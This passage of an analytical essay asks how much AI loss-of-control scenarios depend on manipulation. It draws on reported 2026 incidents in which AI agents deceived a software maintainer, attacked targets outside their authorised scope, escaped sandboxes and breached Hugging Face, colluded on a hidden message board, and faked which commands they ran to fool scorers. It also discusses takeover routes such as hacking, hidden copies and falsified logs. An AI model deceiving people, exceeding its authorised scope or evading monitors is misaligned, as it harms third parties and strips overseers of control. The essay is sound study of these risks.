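Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that someone who reads a model's reasoning to check for trouble may find a harmful action described as harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason, which is in tension with its assurance that its systems would have caught it.

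In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic restarted the model partway through the original run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Every replay began in the middle of a run that had led to an attack, so the 83% doesn't measure how likely Mythos 5 is to attack somebody in ordinary use. The results do suggest that the original attack was not a fluke once the model had got that far, and that the same circumstances don't lead every model to attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could be due to better training, or to the models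 noticing that they were being tested.

In August, AISI also said that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, whose scope the two organisations were still discussing. AISI had not published such a review on its blog by 26 October.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

The July incident involved too few runs to measure how common such behaviour is, so AISI used it to design a test in which no real person could receive an email. It ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model, again with the cyber filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never carried out a complete attack on software outside the exercise, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used them to argue against security reviews that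 had correctly found problems.

When AISI changed the instructions to limit the exercise explicitly to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked other targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

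The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may exaggerate the change in willingness, because a model can only complete an attack it is capable of. An older model might have started the same attack and given up halfway. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in these unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole rise. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

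OpenAI says in its safety documentation that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be true. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and a model could improve on average across such tasks while doing worse in a scenario built to resemble the one in which another model had misbehaved. A company deciding whether to let Astra tidy up its code would care more about the average, but the result from the scenario would matter more to someone worried about loss of control.

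### An assigned task and a bid for control

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks people have made too much of the July incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She attributes the behaviour to the old problem of systems finding shortcuts their designers didn't intend, and worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems. He replies that the agents repeatedly chose routes nobody had authorised, and that AI companies still can't prevent this despite a financial incentive worth billions of dollars.

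Mitchell is right about the goal. The agent was trying to retrieve a piece of data because AISI had told it to. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that it aimed to keep running after it had succeeded, or that it had any use for the software project except as a way to get the data. It didn't try to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems. An agent trying to take control would presumably have focused more on AISI than on a volunteer programmer.

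The people the agent deceived also had no authority over it. The maintainer could reject a software change but couldn't switch the agent off or give it more power. In Anthropic's blackmail simulations, the target could shut the model down, but he was fictional. Neither case involves a system manipulating a real person to escape that person's control.

Christiano and others who fear a takeover think the difference is smaller than it looks. They argue that control is only a subgoal, and that the goal it serves may well be one that people assigned. The July agent already did something very similar on a small scale. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, but it began to do so because a person stood between it and a piece of data, and it continued after somebody caught it. Christiano treats the incident as an early example of an agent getting around a human obstacle. They would say that if a similar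 agent had a task that takes a year, the person in its way might be an engineer who wants to stop it early.

This is a reasonable inference about willingness, and the October findings strengthen it, because they make it harder to believe that the model would have stopped had it known the maintainer was real. But training might well affect a model's willingness to deceive its own operators differently from its willingness to deceive strangers. Fooling people is a normal part of hacking, and a model trained on security exercises may have learned that it is allowed. No legitimate task involves fooling the people who set it, and developers have strong reasons to penalise such deception whenever they notice it.

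How reassuring this is depends on how often operators notice that an agent is tricking them. If they notice, the agent will usually get a bad score in training, but if the trick succeeds, it will get a good one.

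## How much the loss-of-control case depends on manipulation

If developers trained manipulation out of their systems completely, or if people turned out to be impossible to manipulate, part of the case for expecting a loss of control would disappear. How large a part depends on whether a system could gain control by manipulation alone, whether it could do so without manipulation, and how much manipulation would help it gain control by other means.

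A man trying to get into an office building at night illustrates the difference. If he can talk the caretaker into opening the door, talk is sufficient. It isn't necessary if he can also pick the lock on the back door, or if the company gave him a key last year and forgot about it. If the caretaker can see the back door from his desk, talk can still help, because a friend can distract him with a long complaint over the phone while the man picks the lock. A caretaker nobody could fool would stop the man from talking his way in and would make the lock harder to pick, but the key would still work.

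Hinton's claim, at its most sweeping, is that manipulation would be enough for an AI to gain control. Refuting that claim rules out one route. To dismiss the whole loss-of-control case on the grounds that persuasion is weak, a sceptic would have to show that every route requires manipulation, a much stronger claim that few people on either side have made.

### What remains of each argument

If AI systems could not manipulate people, Hinton's remark that all a system has to do is persuade would be wrong, but he would still have reason to worry because he also expects cyberattacks. Bostrom's machine would have to hack its way out of its box instead of persuading someone to release it, but it could then build its own technology as before. Carlsmith's argument would need a lower probability but no new premise. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to remove Sable's lies from their scenario, but they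 could keep their general claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

Karnofsky's copies and Christiano's agents would lose more without manipulation, because both need human allies early on. In principle they could still pay people or make them honest promises. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists three things a rogue system could do while it still depended on human labour: covertly influence leaders and public opinion, pay people or companies to carry out tasks, and hack critical infrastructure. Strictly speaking, ruling out manipulation would remove only the covert influence. But few people would knowingly work for an AI system that was trying to take over, so it would have to lie to most of the people it paid about who was paying them or why. If it couldn't lie, it could hire only people who didn't ask about this or didn't mind the answer.

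Kulveit and colleagues' argument hardly depends on manipulation, since the bank in their example hands over its lending to AI for good commercial reasons. People can also drift into handing over decisions without pressure from competitors. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux worries about people off-loading their decisions to machines, and wonders how we would know if we had started to lose our agency.

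*The AI risk repository* (2024), which classifies risks described in other publications, also treats manipulation as a means to an end: a misaligned system might use persuasion or deception to get people to give it access to resources or weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which combination or level of capabilities a loss of control would require. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also found no clear consensus, so it remains unsettled how much such help matters.

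### RAND's four requirements

The published work that comes closest to claiming that an AI system would need to manipulate people is also from RAND, an American research organisation. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to describe how AI could kill every human being, and expected to fail. They considered only whether a system could succeed, not whether it would want to.

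Michael Vermeer describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases could probably kill more, but the system would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team took deliberate warming of the climate more seriously, because a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable.

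RAND's researchers concluded that AI would need four things to bring about human extinction: that objective, control over key physical systems, the means to keep running without human maintainers, and "the ability to persuade or deceive humans to take actions and avoid detection" (The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). Vermeer describes the last requirement as being able to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough to succeed. He says the attempt would fail unless the system had all four.

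RAND therefore treats manipulation as necessary, but only for extinction. Its requirement combines two different tasks, getting people to help and keeping them from noticing, and the scenarios support the need for secrecy better than the need for help. In the disease scenario, a system could handle the pathogens with human assistance or with sufficiently capable robots, so it would need to recruit people only if it had no such robots. It could also hire them, with the difficulty already mentioned. The climate scenario requires the system to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing while hiding its intentions, its actions and their effects. Several hundred megatons of gas would be hard to hide from the people who run the factories and measure the atmosphere without deceiving at least some of them.

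A system could also take control without killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, citing the Netherlands in 1940. The German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or about one in 8,000, and the country then surrendered.

The objection is sound, though the example overstates what the bombing achieved by itself. The German army had already overrun much of the country, and it threatened to bomb Utrecht too. An AI system would need to make an equally frightening threat, and people would have to believe the system was ready to carry it out. But a threat is coercion rather than manipulation, so this route to control would remain open even if nobody could be fooled. RAND's four requirements don't show that it would be closed.

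### An invented example

Suppose a system seeks control and has three routes to it: manipulation, hacking, and authority that people hand over voluntarily. Each succeeds with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, there is no scientific way to calculate the odds even of the outcome as a whole.

If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

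1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

Without manipulation, it is

1 − 0.8² = 0.36,

or about a quarter less. You might expect a third, since one route in three has gone, but in some of the cases where manipulation would have worked, hacking or handover would have worked as well.

Now suppose that half of the successful hacks also need a deceived person, such as an employee who opens an infected file. If nobody can be deceived, the chance of success by hacking falls to 0.1, and the total falls to

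1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28.

That is about 43% less than the original 0.488, even though manipulation was only ever one route of three.

The routes might also succeed or fail together. Perhaps all three succeed at a company that has stopped supervising its systems and fail everywhere else. If they succeed in exactly the same circumstances, the total is 0.2 with or without manipulation, because the company would still lose control through the other two routes.

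Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% overall risk is based partly on a 40% chance that power-seeking, by any means, grows until people can't stop it. If removing manipulation cut that 40% by a quarter, the overall risk would fall to about 4%. A cut of 43% would bring it to about 3%, and if the routes always succeeded or failed together, it would stay at 5%. The risk would not be negligible in any of these cases.

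Manipulation and other routes to AI control, such as hacking, should tend to succeed together, because a system that is very good at hacking is likely to be good at other things too, and an organisation with careless staff often has careless security. This probably makes manipulation matter less than it would if the routes were independent. But many real break-ins start with a deceived employee, which probably makes it matter more.

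The calculation also removes more manipulation than most sceptics would. Narayanan and Kapoor deny only that AI will be much better at manipulation than trained humans, who often get employees to open infected files. If the sceptics are right, a system couldn't gain power through persuasion alone, but it could still use an ordinary phishing email as part of a hack. In the invented example, that would leave the total at 0.36 instead of 0.28.

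People who disagree about persuasion would also start with different estimates for manipulation itself. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed sharply about how effective AI persuasion would be at undermining human control.

### What agents did without persuading anyone

In the summer of 2026, AI agents showed how far a system could get by hacking. OpenAI hadn't given the agents in its cybersecurity tests direct access to the internet. According to Dubach, they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages.

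METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, investigated what the agents did next, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used a hidden message board to help one another cheat. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and later designed a dataset that, once uploaded, made the company's server share unrelated files. Within hours hundreds of other agents were using the same method, and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

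The investigators searched specifically for attempts to deceive humans and found that the agents only rarely seemed to have that aim. A typical example of the worst cases was a proposed software change with a misleading description. OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but that week included the attack.

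Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and credentials for several of its internal systems.

Other companies' agents got into systems they shouldn't have by similar means. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a Gemini model that entered the systems of three companies in May by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials, and Claude models that reached three organisations after a badly configured test gave them internet access. Egan reports that Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its agents in August. A few incidents involved lying to people, including the attempt to deceive the software maintainer in the UK test and a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police, but neither of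 these gave the model control over anything.

These cases show that an AI system can take unauthorised action on a large scale, against well-defended companies, without persuading anybody. Even if sceptics are right about persuasion, that won't prevent another break-in.

They are less informative about whether a system could keep what it gained. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, by Dubach's account, and the company cut them off on 13 July. It then closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and changed the credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents could change the company's private source code, but they couldn't stop its staff from locking them out.

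After OpenAI's agents overloaded Artifactory in early July and caused an outage, the company cleared their message board and patched the flaw they had been exploiting. Within two days, the agents had rebuilt the board by a completely different method (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)). In a separate test, another model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. Access could therefore outlast both a clean-up and the agents that had first obtained it. OpenAI resumed training because it believed it had fixed the problem, so no agent had to persuade it to let the tests continue.

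Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls these "significant loss of control events", but says they have so far happened only in cyberspace. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* also cites a United Nations scientific panel, which defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition, OpenAI plausibly lost control of some of its agents in July, but it did not by the stricter definition, which requires recovery to be extremely difficult or impossible.

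Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the next version to last longer. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his warning from September that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This would be a loss of control by hacking alone, at least at first. Ordinary botnets can last a long time because people don't notice that their computers belong to one. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines seven years later, partly because it had stopped doing much. But people would notice a botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Amodei fears, and would work hard to remove it.

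### Deceiving people who read the logs

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the METR and Redwood investigation, thinks a takeover could begin unnoticed inside an AI company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she describes agents that secretly keep copies of themselves running on the company's computers, compromise its security and monitoring, and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, until the agents control its operations and the development of its future systems. By then, governments and armies may depend on those systems too. In August 2026, she thought agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months, and called the rest plausible.

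In this account, the agents don't have to persuade anyone to give them control. The company hands over its work because the systems are useful, and the agents get the rest by hacking. But they also have to keep people from finding out, and the July agents had already begun to develop ways to do that. In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had made it look as though it was running one command while it ran another. The examples were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their work, but people would have been reading the same transcripts.

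Tampering of this kind counts as deception whenever the aim is to mislead people. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes two ways deception could contribute to a loss of control. A system might deceive its developers and evaluators so that they release it, and it might later use deception to help it take over, neither of which requires eloquence.

The case that persuasion is weak therefore does little to rule out Cotra's scenario. A voter may resist a canvasser's argument, but an engineer who reads a falsified log thinks she is looking at a record of what happened. If she couldn't be deceived at all, most of Cotra's scenario couldn't happen, but someone could accept everything Mercier, Kalla and Broockman say about persuasion and still expect her to believe the log.

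Protecting her is also a different problem from teaching staff to be suspicious. The July agents edited some activity logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from another source, and the investigators did not see the agents alter it. A record the system can't write to would protect even an engineer who trusted the system completely.

Secrecy is the closest thing to a requirement shared by every hostile route to AI control, at least while people can still stop the system. Gradual loss of control, in which people hand it over openly, doesn't require secrecy.

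### Keeping control once a system has it

An AI system that had broken into every computer would still depend on people to supply those computers with electricity, cool them and repair them. The police could also enter a data centre, or an army could bomb it. As long as machines can't supply and maintain themselves or fight off such attacks, the system would need many people to keep working for it, or at least not to act against it.

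Keeping control would depend on people for longer than gaining it, since a hack can be over in a minute but the electricity has to arrive every day. This adds less to the need for manipulation than it might seem to, because most of the people concerned wouldn't need persuading. The staff of a power station keep it running because they are paid to, and because hospitals and their own homes depend on it, so a system could rely on their work without ever communicating with them. To cut off the system, they would have to cut off everyone else as well or find out which buildings it was using.

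The German occupiers of the Netherlands also relied on local workers after 1940. Most Dutch civil servants stayed in their jobs, and the trains kept running. In September 1944, the railway workers went on strike at the request of their government in exile. The Germans brought in German railwaymen to keep the military trains moving, and held the west of the country until the following May. An AI system without capable robots would have no replacement workers to bring in. It would have to get its workers back by paying them, threatening them or misleading them about what they were working for. If manipulation were impossible, it could only pay or threaten them.

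RAND also points out that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A system that wanted to survive would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, and perhaps to bargain with them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that a self-preserving system that was useful to us but couldn't overpower us might make a deal that benefited both sides, but expects the deal to last only until the system could take over. Until then, the system would have good reason to hide its goals and pretend to share ours, so manipulation would probably be most useful to it during this period.

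Robots would shorten that stage. RAND researchers have raised the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". An AI system that could push out that update would get some of the labour it had previously needed from people by hacking instead. How much it got would depend on what the robots could do, since a robot that stacks shelves can't repair an electrical transformer. The robots would also need spare parts from factories that still had people working in them, at least for a while.
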